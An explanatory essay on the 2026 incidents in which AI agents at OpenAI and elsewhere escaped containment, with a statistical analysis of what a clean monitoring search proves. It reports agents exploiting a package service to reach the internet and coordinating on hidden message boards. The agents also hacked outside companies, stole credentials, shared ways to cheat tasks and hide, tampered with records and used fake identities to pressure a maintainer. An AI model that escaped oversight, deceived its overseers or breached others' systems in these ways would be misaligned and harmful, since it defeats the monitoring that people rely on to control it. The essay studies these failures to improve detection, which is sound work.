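# How a lab could justify claiming that an AI agent never left its network

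## What does it mean for an AI agent to leave a network?

On 31 July 2026 Reuters reported that, according to one unnamed source, none of the AI agents in a set of newly discovered escapes at OpenAI was "thought to have left" the company's network. An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools that let it act on computers as well as write text. OpenAI had been testing such agents in closed environments, and some had got out. It is hard to say what would have made the source's claim false, because an agent has several parts on different machines, and some of them can cross the edge of a network while the rest stay inside.

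The sourcing was thin. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the escapes, but only one of them spoke about the network. Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens* (2026) says that "none of the agents were thought to have left OpenAI's network", which leaves open who thought so and on what grounds. OpenAI did not adopt the claim. Its spokesperson pointed to an earlier statement that the company was reviewing "broader activity from our models". Reuters could not establish how many escapes occurred, when they happened or in what circumstances, and its sources said that OpenAI and outside experts were still examining log data from earlier in the year.

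The hedges were soon dropped. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. An AI-generated summary there, titled *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), includes the unqualified clause "though no agents left OpenAI's network". The previous sentence mentions breaches at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and at the cloud computing company Modal. On any ordinary reading, an agent that breaks into another company has left its own company's network. The summary makes sense only if "left" means something much narrower than reaching an outside computer.

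### The parts of an agent

An AI agent's model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that were fixed by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, but they need a program called an inference runtime to load them onto graphics processors and compute the model's output. A second program, the harness, runs the agent in a loop. In each round, it sends the model its instructions and the history so far, passes any command in the reply to a computer for execution, and returns the result to the model. Most agents also have credentials for accounts and services, such as passwords and access keys, and notes that they or other agents have saved to files. An agent's actions can affect any machine that its commands reach.

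*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) treats weights, runtime and harness together as what an agent must move to reproduce itself, and counts a copy as a success only once it answers requests on the new machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes nearly the same list in its definition of self-replication: model weights, application code and runtime environment. In the first paper's tests, the researchers got open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to copy themselves this way. The Claude and GPT models in the same tests could not transfer their own weights because the researchers reached them only through an API, which lets users send requests to a company's model without getting the model itself.

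A commercial lab's agent usually runs across separate groups of servers. The weights are on one group and the commands execute on another. The harness may run on either, and a credential can be anywhere the agent has written it down. The question of where the agent is therefore has several correct answers.

### The edge of the network

A lab's network here means the set of machines that the lab administers, including those it rents from cloud companies. Its boundary is wherever traffic passes to machines that someone else administers, and the lab sets rules there about which connections to allow. The network contains smaller enclosures such as sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud",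 where the model's commands run.

So an agent can break out of its sandbox and still be on the lab's network, which is probably what Reuters' source meant by calling the escapes "limited in nature". A container, the isolated environment in which an agent works, can also be intact and have an open internet connection. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explained that it controlled an agent's network boundary separately from the container.

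It also matters whose network is meant, because labs let outsiders test their models. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026, it ran the agents in its own research environment, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A statement about what left "OpenAI's network" would not have covered those runs.

Egress is any traffic that goes out of a network. Exfiltration is narrower. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) defines it, following the US standards agency NIST, as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". For an AI lab, the information that matters most is weights and credentials. NIST uses another term, information exchange, for access to data or its transfer across a system's authorisation boundary "in order to accomplish a mission or business function". The same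 traffic can be either one depending on what the lab had allowed, so a traffic record alone cannot show whether exfiltration took place.

### Four senses of leaving

An agent may have left a network in any of these senses:

1. The agent caused a connection to a system outside the network.
2. Data or credentials went out of the network.
3. Code that the agent controls kept running on machines outside.
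4. A copy of the agent's weights went out.

Sense 1 requires at least one successful request, so a blocked attempt does not count. The word "caused" is hard to apply because a machine other than the agent's own may make the connection. For example, a lab may deny its sandbox all internet access but let it request software packages from an internal service, which fetches them from outside. An indirect path is a route out through a permitted internal service that can itself reach the outside. Where such a service exists, almost any agent that installs a package has left the network under the loosest reading of sense 1, with the lab's permission. A lab that denies that its agent left in sense 1 will usually mean that the agent caused no connections the lab had not permitted. In that case, the lab should say what it had permitted.

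Any connection carries some data out, if only the address of the page that the agent requested, so sense 2 is worth asserting or denying only when the data should have stayed inside. Fortune (2026) reported a small example in which OpenAI's agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Those requests put the agents' queries for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key, into a log that anyone could see. A key can leak this way without a break-in, and stopping the agent does not undo the leak. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model under test at AISI reused an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible.

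A claim about "exfiltration" is ambiguous unless it names the network that the data left. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model took credentials from a security firm and sent them to a collection point that the model had set up. This was exfiltration from the security firm's network, but it does not establish whether anything confidential left the network where the agent was working.

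In sense 3, an agent leaves its network when a program keeps running on somebody else's machine after the agent's request has ended. The clearest example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was running the models on its own systems for an internal test, but their commands executed on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. A script that an agent had installed there kept fetching new instructions. Reuters wrote of an agent that "went haywire for days inside another company's network", which is accurate in senses 1 and 3, since neither requires a copy of the weights outside OpenAI. Switching off the lab's model can therefore leave the outside code in place for the machine's owner to find and remove.

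The security firm's scanner in Anthropic's account is a less clear case. Claude had published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. If a scanner runs a program once and then deletes it, sense 3 is barely true, though the single run was enough for the package to take the firm's credentials. It helps to ask a lab what it means by "kept running", because a program that ran for a second and one that is still running call for different responses.

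The harness can also leave the network without the model. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a set of replication tests, explains that a closed model's agent can reproduce by copying only its program and configuration, since the copy can keep calling the model over the API, whereas an open model's agent has to copy the weights too. A copied harness would look to most people like an escaped agent, because it would act from an outside machine with its own instructions and notes. But it falls under sense 3, and the lab can still cut off its access to the model by refusing its requests.

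In sense 4 the lab loses that hold, because anyone with the weights and hardware to run them no longer needs anything from the lab. The copy must be complete, since a fragment of the weights will not ordinarily run as the original model, but it does not have to be running. Files in a storage account are enough. The weights are also much larger than an access key, which is a short string of characters. A model with 122 billion parameters, like the largest one in Air and colleagues' tests, takes up 122 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. The question is moot for an open-weight model, because its weights were already public.

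Weights are data, so sense 4 implies sense 2, and unless somebody carries a disk out of the building, senses 2 and 3 both require a connection. A lab that could rule out sense 1 in its widest form, which includes indirect paths, would therefore have ruled out the other three. If it claims only that there was "no connection that we had not permitted", the inference fails, because data can leave over a permitted connection too. Ruling out senses 2, 3 or 4 never rules out sense 1, and ruling out sense 4 alone excludes very little. In a post about break-ins at three outside organisations, Anthropic could still write that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of its July cases.

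Reuters' source most likely meant sense 1, because the same article says the Hugging Face agent was inside another company's network and treats the newly found escapes as milder. That would make this the most demanding of the four denials, and it rests on one anonymous person's account of what people thought while the log review was still under way. The OECD's summary, which includes breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, would be true only in something closer to sense 4, but it probably combined two separate sets of incidents.

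### Breaking out, an open door, and permission

"Escape" describes how an agent got outside access, not what crossed the network boundary. The disclosures of 2026 include three quite different routes to that access.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke out of a test environment that gave them no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied software packages.

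Anthropic's Claude agents had internet access because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside testing firm, Irregular. Neither company knew, and the prompts told Claude that it had no access. Anthropic later counted four incidents of this kind. OpenAI had a similar incident at Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the exercise's fictional target. The company noted that this "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape".

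AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could fetch tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent used that access for unsanctioned actions, 19 in all. In the worst sequence, an agent invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. AISI discovered the episode because its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute stressed that this was "not a case of a model escaping" its sandbox. That is accurate, but agents had certainly left the network in sense 1, with permission to connect but not to do what they then did.

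The route an agent takes out of a network affects what a lab is likely to notice. Breaking out tends to leave traces, such as a blocked request or an account that should not exist. If the lab left a route open by mistake, an agent can use it without any control refusing it, and a lab that searches only for signs of forced exit will find none. If the agent misuses access the lab granted, its improper connections are mixed in with legitimate ones, and somebody has to judge what each connection was for. The claim "We found no sandbox escape" therefore covers only the first route.

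The evidence a lab needs also depends on which sense it wants to deny. For sense 1, it needs records of outgoing connections, both from the sandbox and from every internal service that could have connected on the agent's behalf. For sense 2, it needs some knowledge of what those connections carried, and a list of the secrets the agent could access, to check whether anyone has used them since. For sense 3, much of the best evidence is on other people's machines, and the owners may not have noticed anything. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its July post had detected the intrusion. For sense 4, the lab needs to know what read the weight files, and whether enough data went out, in one transfer or many small ones, to make up a copy.

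## How did OpenAI's statements about escaped agents hold up in 2026?

OpenAI worded its July 2026 statements about escaped agents carefully, and little in them has turned out to be false as written, but they were a poor guide to what had happened. On 31 July, Reuters' source said that none of the agents in the newly found escapes was thought to have left the network. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet by an unauthorized route more than nine weeks earlier, and an internal team had seen some of this activity at the time.

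### Signals from May to early July

The agents took an indirect route, getting the internal service that supplied their software packages to make other requests for them. The table of key events in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first such request to 26 May, but lists a request on 4 June as the first to an "arbitrary" destination. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August dates the first request to an arbitrary destination to 26 May as well, so the earlier date is probably right.

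OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but by late May they had been exchanging messages through the package service for two weeks. This started on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found the note and added their own. Some later messages shared ways that agents had discovered to reach the internet.

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access". So OpenAI had evidence that agents were leaving its network, in sense 1, about six weeks before the intrusion that made the news. But in early July, according to the technical report, the existence of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response.

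That same day, other agents in a research run were using the web with permission, through a cache that fetched content under OpenAI's controls. They found six Hugging Face access keys that users had left exposed, used them to write to the site, and ran a small program of their own on its hosting service. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. But these agents had left the network in senses 1 and 3 without breaking out of anything.

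The first automated alarm in OpenAI's account came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep in the research environment. Something was checking many machines for network entry points that would respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Their advice was understandable because hacking activity is expected in such a test, but the agents had obtained administrator control of the package service the day before.

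Late on 4 July the service broke down under the agents' traffic. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day, so anyone who checked would have had good reason to think the repair had worked. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again through the same service, and they had a new message board by that afternoon.

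Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas its blog post of the same day says "should have". In the post, OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. In early July the responders were trying to find out who had taken over a service and how to get it back. They could have done both without learning whether agents had used that service to leave the network.

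### The intrusion and its discovery

On 9 July OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then reached it through the package service. The same day, agents ran code inside an application that a customer was hosting at Modal. On 10 July an agent posted 14 exposed Hugging Face keys to the message board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the incident with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in the period under investigation, and that 700 of those agents later took part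 in the attack.

Although the message board was on OpenAI's own network, OpenAI took another week to connect any of this with an outside intrusion. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

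According to the technical report's account of the response, one ExploitGym run also led to the extraction of OpenAI's signing key for the package service "to an external site". Agents used that key to forge administrator credentials for the service. This was exfiltration from OpenAI's network, in sense 2, and it has had far less attention than the data the agents took from Hugging Face. The key's extraction is consistent with OpenAI's assurance that the incident had no impact on customer data, because a signing key is not customer data.

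Hugging Face published its account on 16 July. It had detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI tools, and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole campaign to an autonomous agent system but says the company did not know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data.

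OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. It had detected unusual requests involving the package service's accounts and permissions. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. The alarm led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion, although the company says the agents' attacks on its own infrastructure played no part in that compromise. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, it is not clear that any internal alarm would have led OpenAI to Hugging Face.

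Linking the two incidents required records from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account.

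OpenAI disclosed its role in a post on 21 July. It wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the alert on 19 July, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. The post did not give the order of events. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before hearing from OpenAI about the intrusion. OpenAI has said that Reuters' account contained inaccuracies, but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

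### The July statements beside the August report

On 28 July, a week after the admission, OpenAI updated its post to say that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident, and into "a few accounts" during other evaluations. The agents had used one of the four accounts as a relay and staging point, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said its review so far had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion. An update the next day added that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check OpenAI's understanding of events, and that METR and Redwood were assessing the models' behaviour.

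Also on 28 July, Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to the press that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). This is consistent with OpenAI's distinction between an account and a platform. The agents took over a customer's application, but the technical report later quoted Modal as saying that its platform and isolation were not compromised "in any way", so the two companies agree on the facts.

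The sentence about severity covers only activity that OpenAI had identified by 28 July and that was comparable with a platform-level break-in at another company. The first internet access in May was less serious than that, so the August report does not contradict the sentence. But a reader in July had little reason to suspect anything like the May events, because OpenAI's posts had explained the internet access as something that models did in a hacking test with reduced safeguards. The August documents describe agents getting out during training runs in May and June, weeks before the July test.

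Even in August, someone who read only the technical report's introduction would have dated the first unpermitted access six weeks too late. The introduction says that agents got around the controls "starting on July 8", which is correct for the Hugging Face incident it describes. OpenAI had disclosed part of the earlier history on 6 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Axios covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

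It is not public whether the May events were among the escapes that Reuters' source meant. If they were, the source's claim was false in sense 1, because agents had caused outside connections that OpenAI had not permitted. If they were not, the claim may have been true of the escapes it covered, but it did not apply to the May events. Reuters reported that investigators were going through logs from earlier in the year, which suggests that the May events were included. The source's description of the escapes as limited fits less well, unless the investigators had so far found the message board but not the outgoing requests. In either case, a team at OpenAI had seen disallowed internet access two months earlier, so people at the company differed in what they "thought" on 31 July.

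In a letter of 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, asked OpenAI how many times its models had obtained unauthorised access to the internet from training or evaluation environments. OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to documents that were already public. In a footnote, it acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar (2026) complained in a second letter, dated 2 September, that the company had declined to describe or count these activities. He also asked whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action by the models involved, "and on what basis". METR and Redwood could not provide the missing information about the earlier activities because their review did not go back to May.

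Rep. Greg Casar's office made a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), saying that the company had not addressed his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. He set both companies a deadline of 15 September. Senator Blumenthal (2026) then asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorised activities. His letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while".

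None of the disclosures discussed here includes Casar's count. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had a handful or thousands of unpermitted connections before July, and they cannot judge how often its containment worked.

### What people outside OpenAI found

In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd of the Nightingale collective were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour when they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. The agents had used the site as another message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

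The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents was circumstantial but fairly strong. About half of them used names that suggested a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the edits also stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had found the wiki and shut the agents down.

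Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI answered that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it. The company also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. After the story was published, OpenAI confirmed the episode in a statement. In it, OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment, meaning that the models had not followed human intentions, and compared it to cases already disclosed, but did not say when it had found out. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when.

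OpenAI's point about scope is fair, because a report on one incident can be accurate and still leave readers unaware of another from the same months. But someone trying to establish whether agents had left the network needs to know about both incidents.

The wiki may not count as an escape, although Reuters' headline called it a "breakout" and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took it as a sign that "maybe agent escapes are the new normal" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The researchers believe that these agents, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face, had authorised access to the web, though Von Arx doubted that OpenAI had meant them to write on it. If that is right, the agents left the network in sense 1 with permission to connect, and then misused that permission. The wiki would therefore refute a claim that OpenAI's agents had done nothing on the internet without the company's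 approval, but not a claim that no agent got out of containment.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported on 9 September that the agents had searched for exposed access keys and used them to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. They had also made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and had exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some of them about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The researchers stressed that the agents had got around restrictions on automated access to the FBI site but had not hacked a private database. On the researchers' reading, none of this required breaking out of a sandbox, so it would be a mistake to count these sites as containment failures.

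Some of the activity found on other sites may not have come from OpenAI's agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to an AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. He was sharing new sites within hours of the first report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites by 10 September. Much of it lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the agents' posts but could not see who was running them, and they had not traced most of the new sites to any company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

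In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) lists the breach of an Australian government website among the recently disclosed episodes involving OpenAI's systems, but does not say whether the agents had authorised web access. The case is good evidence that agents intruded on somebody else's system, but without knowing what access they had, we can't tell from it whether OpenAI's containment failed.

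### Later disclosures, and the use of outside traces

OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework in September. The first batch had six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the new cases "critical", and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

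Most of the 19 cases had already taken place when OpenAI wrote in its July update that its review had identified nothing else as severe as Hugging Face. That statement may still be true. In late September, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was calling Hugging Face the most severe incident. Whether the two "critical" cases change that depends on where Hugging Face would fall on the same scale. But the July statement covered only what the review had found "to date", and the review had a long way to go. Altman later admitted that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

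The full number of incidents is much larger than 19, but it is hard to say what it measures. Mills' sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts, and some of the testing was designed to provoke misbehaviour. Sandbox escapes are one of several categories, and Mills gives no separate figure for them, so the total can't be used to answer Casar.

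Mills also mentions that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. In August, OpenAI had said that the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data. Both statements can be true because the August statement covered only that incident, but a user who had read it as a general assurance would have been wrong.

OpenAI's internal records produced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July and provided most of the detailed timeline. But in the second week of July, when OpenAI was running its cyber tests again after a repair that seemed to have worked, evidence that agents had got out and were doing damage was accumulating on Hugging Face's servers. Some of the attackers tried to falsify OpenAI's records, but tampering with those records alone could not remove the evidence on Hugging Face's servers. The wiki is a weaker example of the value of outside evidence because, if Reuters'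 sources are right, OpenAI already knew about it and the outside traces corrected only the public account.

Traces outside the lab's network seldom identify the agent. Hugging Face described the attack in detail on 16 July but did not know whose model was behind it, and the volunteers who followed the wiki agents had the same problem. Only the lab has the records that link a message or a stolen key to a particular run.

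A lab is also better placed to search than Wiedermann-Möller, who had only the names and phrases that agents had left in public. The lab knows what tasks it set, which keys its agents found and what they called themselves. Before it says that none of its agents left its network, it can search the open web for those details and ask the owners of the services the agents were trying to reach.

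## When does finding nothing count as evidence that nothing happened?

Suppose a lab searches its logs and the open web for signs that an agent left its network, and finds none. How strongly this suggests that nothing happened depends on how likely the search was to find an escape if there had been one. A search that would almost certainly have found an escape provides strong evidence, while one that had little chance of finding it provides almost none, however long it took.

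People often respond to a clean result with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Altman and Bland used it as the title of a 1995 paper criticizing doctors who called a clinical trial "negative" when the trial had been too small to find anything. In one of their examples, researchers compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800. If the treatments really differed by an amount that mattered, the trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result, yet the researchers concluded that the two were equally effective. At the usual threshold, two identical treatments would also give a significant result about 5% of the time, by chance. The lack of a significant result was therefore about equally likely whether the treatments were identical or differed by that amount, so it was no evidence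 for either view.

Taken literally, though, the slogan is wrong. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. If an escape makes a lab more likely to find a trace, it also makes the lab less likely to find none, so finding none must be at least slight evidence against an escape. But finding a trace and finding none can differ greatly in strength as evidence. In Sober's main example, a fossil of an intermediate form between two species is strong evidence that they share an ancestor, but failing to find one is weak evidence that they don't, because few animals leave fossils that anyone digs up.

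When someone says there is no evidence of a link, Altman and Bland recommend asking whether there is any information at all. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's agents did not go back to May, so the lack of reported escapes in May is not evidence for or against escapes that month.

### Bayes' rule for a clean search

The sensitivity of a check, *s*, is the probability that it raises an alarm if the event did happen, and the miss rate is one minus this. Let *p* be the prior, meaning the probability of an escape before anyone looked at the search result. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an escape after a clean search:

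P(escape | clean search) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the probability that an agent escaped and the search missed it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no agent escaped, assuming the search always finds nothing in that case. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives an equivalent formula for working out whether a livestock population is free of a disease.

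With a prior of 5%, 50 out of 1,000 labs in this position have had an escape. A search with a sensitivity of 90% misses five of those 50, and the other 950 labs all get a clean result. So five of the 955 labs with clean results, or about 0.5%, have had an escape. With a sensitivity of 50% the figure is 2.6%, and with 10% it is 4.5%, barely below the prior. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the prior, and a lab would have to test its own monitoring to find the sensitivity.

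The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a finding is under one explanation as under another. For a search with sensitivity s, a clean result is 1/(1 − s) times as probable if the agent didn't escape as if it did. The ratio is 10 at 90% sensitivity, 2 at 50%, and only 1.1 at 10%.

A lab can easily overstate *s* by quoting how well a monitor performs on the data it receives. If a monitor catches 90% of the escapes that appear in its logs, but the logs cover only 60% of the ways out, *s* is about 54%. The value of *s* also depends on what the lab is denying. A check that would almost certainly detect a full set of model weights leaving the network may almost never detect a single access key, so the lab needs a separate figure for each sense in which an agent could have left.

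### Why a second check adds less than it seems to

Labs usually have several checks, and combining them can make an undetected escape look very unlikely. If two checks each miss 10% of escapes and their failures are independent, both will miss only 1% of escapes. With the 5% prior, a clean result from both would leave a probability of about 0.05% that the agent escaped.

Now suppose that one escape in twenty disables both checks at once. The pair misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or about 6% of escapes. The probability of an escape after a clean result is then 0.3%, six times the result for independent checks. A third check with the same 10% miss rate and the same weakness only lowers the combined miss rate to 5.1%, and adding more checks of this kind can't lower it below 5%.

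Shared weaknesses like this are common. Two monitors that read the same log both miss whatever it omits. Two tools that use the same stored credentials are both at risk if an agent obtains those credentials, as agents at OpenAI did with the monitoring tool's credentials in July. On-call staff can also be a shared weakness, because if they believe that hacking activity is normal in a certain test, they may dismiss alarms from every tool monitoring it.

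A lab needs to know how often its second check catches the escapes that the first one missed. This rate may be much lower than the second check's overall sensitivity. Sergeant has a correction for surveillance programmes that overlap because they test the same herds. It avoids counting the same coverage twice, but it still treats the tests' errors as independent, so it would not correct for a shared log or a stolen credential that could make both checks miss the same escape.

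### No escapes in a thousand runs

A lab that has seen no escapes in many runs can also estimate how high the escape rate might be. If the true rate is *r* per run, the probability that *n* independent runs are all free of escapes is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate, a method they call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. For example, 100 operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of up to 3%.

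The rule assumes that the check detects every escape. If it detects only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × s). For 1,000 runs with no detected escape, the bound is 0.3% with a perfect check, 0.6% if the check catches half of escapes, and 3% if it catches a tenth. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the plan for a survey of coronavirus infections in England, makes the same kind of allowance. It assumes that a self-administered test would detect 65% of infections, and calculates that 476 tests in an area with no positives would exclude a prevalence above 1.2%. The corrected rule of three gives a slightly less cautious bound of 1.0%.

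Even a very low escape rate doesn't mean that no escape happened. Suppose a lab has 300,000 runs on record, searches 3,000 of them at random and finds no escape. The upper bound on the escape rate is 0.1%, which allows for up to about 300 escapes in the whole record. If there was exactly one, the sample had a 1% chance of including it.

When the number of cases is fixed, the chance of finding one depends on the share of the population searched. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US agriculture department's animal health service, gives an example with ten infected animals and a test that detects 86% of infections. To be confident of detecting the infection, a vet would have to test 59 animals in a herd of 200, or 300 in a herd of 1,000, which is about 30% in both cases. If only one animal is infected, testing the entire herd gives an 86% chance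 of finding it. A lab that claims there wasn't even one escape is in the same position as a vet looking for one infected animal. It has to search every run, and its confidence can't exceed the sensitivity of the search.

The rule of three also requires runs to be independent and alike, and AI agents' runs are often neither. Suppose a lab has records of 9,900 ordinary coding runs and 100 hacking tests, all clean. The bound on the escape rate is 0.03% for the whole set, but 3% for the hacking tests alone, where an escape is most likely. Runs also aren't independent if agents can pass on what they learn. OpenAI's agents, for example, used their message board to share ways to reach the internet. Once one agent has told the others a way out, earlier clean runs are a poor guide to later ones.

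The three failed attempts to get out through OpenAI's rebuilt package service in July are a small example of the same problem. Even if they had been independent trials, three failures would only lower the 95% upper bound on the chance of success to 63%. (The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few trials.) Agents soon got through the service again.

More runs don't help if the agent adapts to the monitor. The corrected rule treats the sensitivity, *s*, as a constant, but an agent that can recognise monitoring may behave well whenever it expects to be caught, which would make the sensitivity lowest in the runs where it escapes. If the sensitivity in those runs is 0.3%, 1,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 100% on the escape rate.

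### How countries show that they are free of a disease

Veterinary authorities have a lot of experience with claims of absence, because a country may have to show that it does not have a certain disease before it can trade animals freely. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (2024) describes the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The reference method comes from *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007), which models each part of a country's surveillance as a scenario tree. The branches of the tree are the routes by which that part could detect an infected animal. Each step on a branch has a probability, and multiplying these gives the chance of detection by that route. The analyst then combines these chances across branches and animals, allowing for parts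 that are not independent, to get the sensitivity of the whole system, and uses it in Bayes' rule.

*Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) used this method to assess whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a dangerous fox tapeworm. Pigs can carry it too, but the researchers estimated that a meat inspector would notice the damage in an infected pig's liver about 10% of the time, would then send a sample to the laboratory about 20% of the time, and that the laboratory would recognise the parasite about 40% of the time. Together, these estimates give a less than 1% chance of detecting an infected pig. Sweden's inspections of 88,000 pigs over ten years therefore added almost no evidence, and most of the evidence came from fewer than 3,000 foxes. Similarly, a lab's search of millions of log entries may add little evidence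 that an agent never left its network if the search was unlikely to detect an escape.

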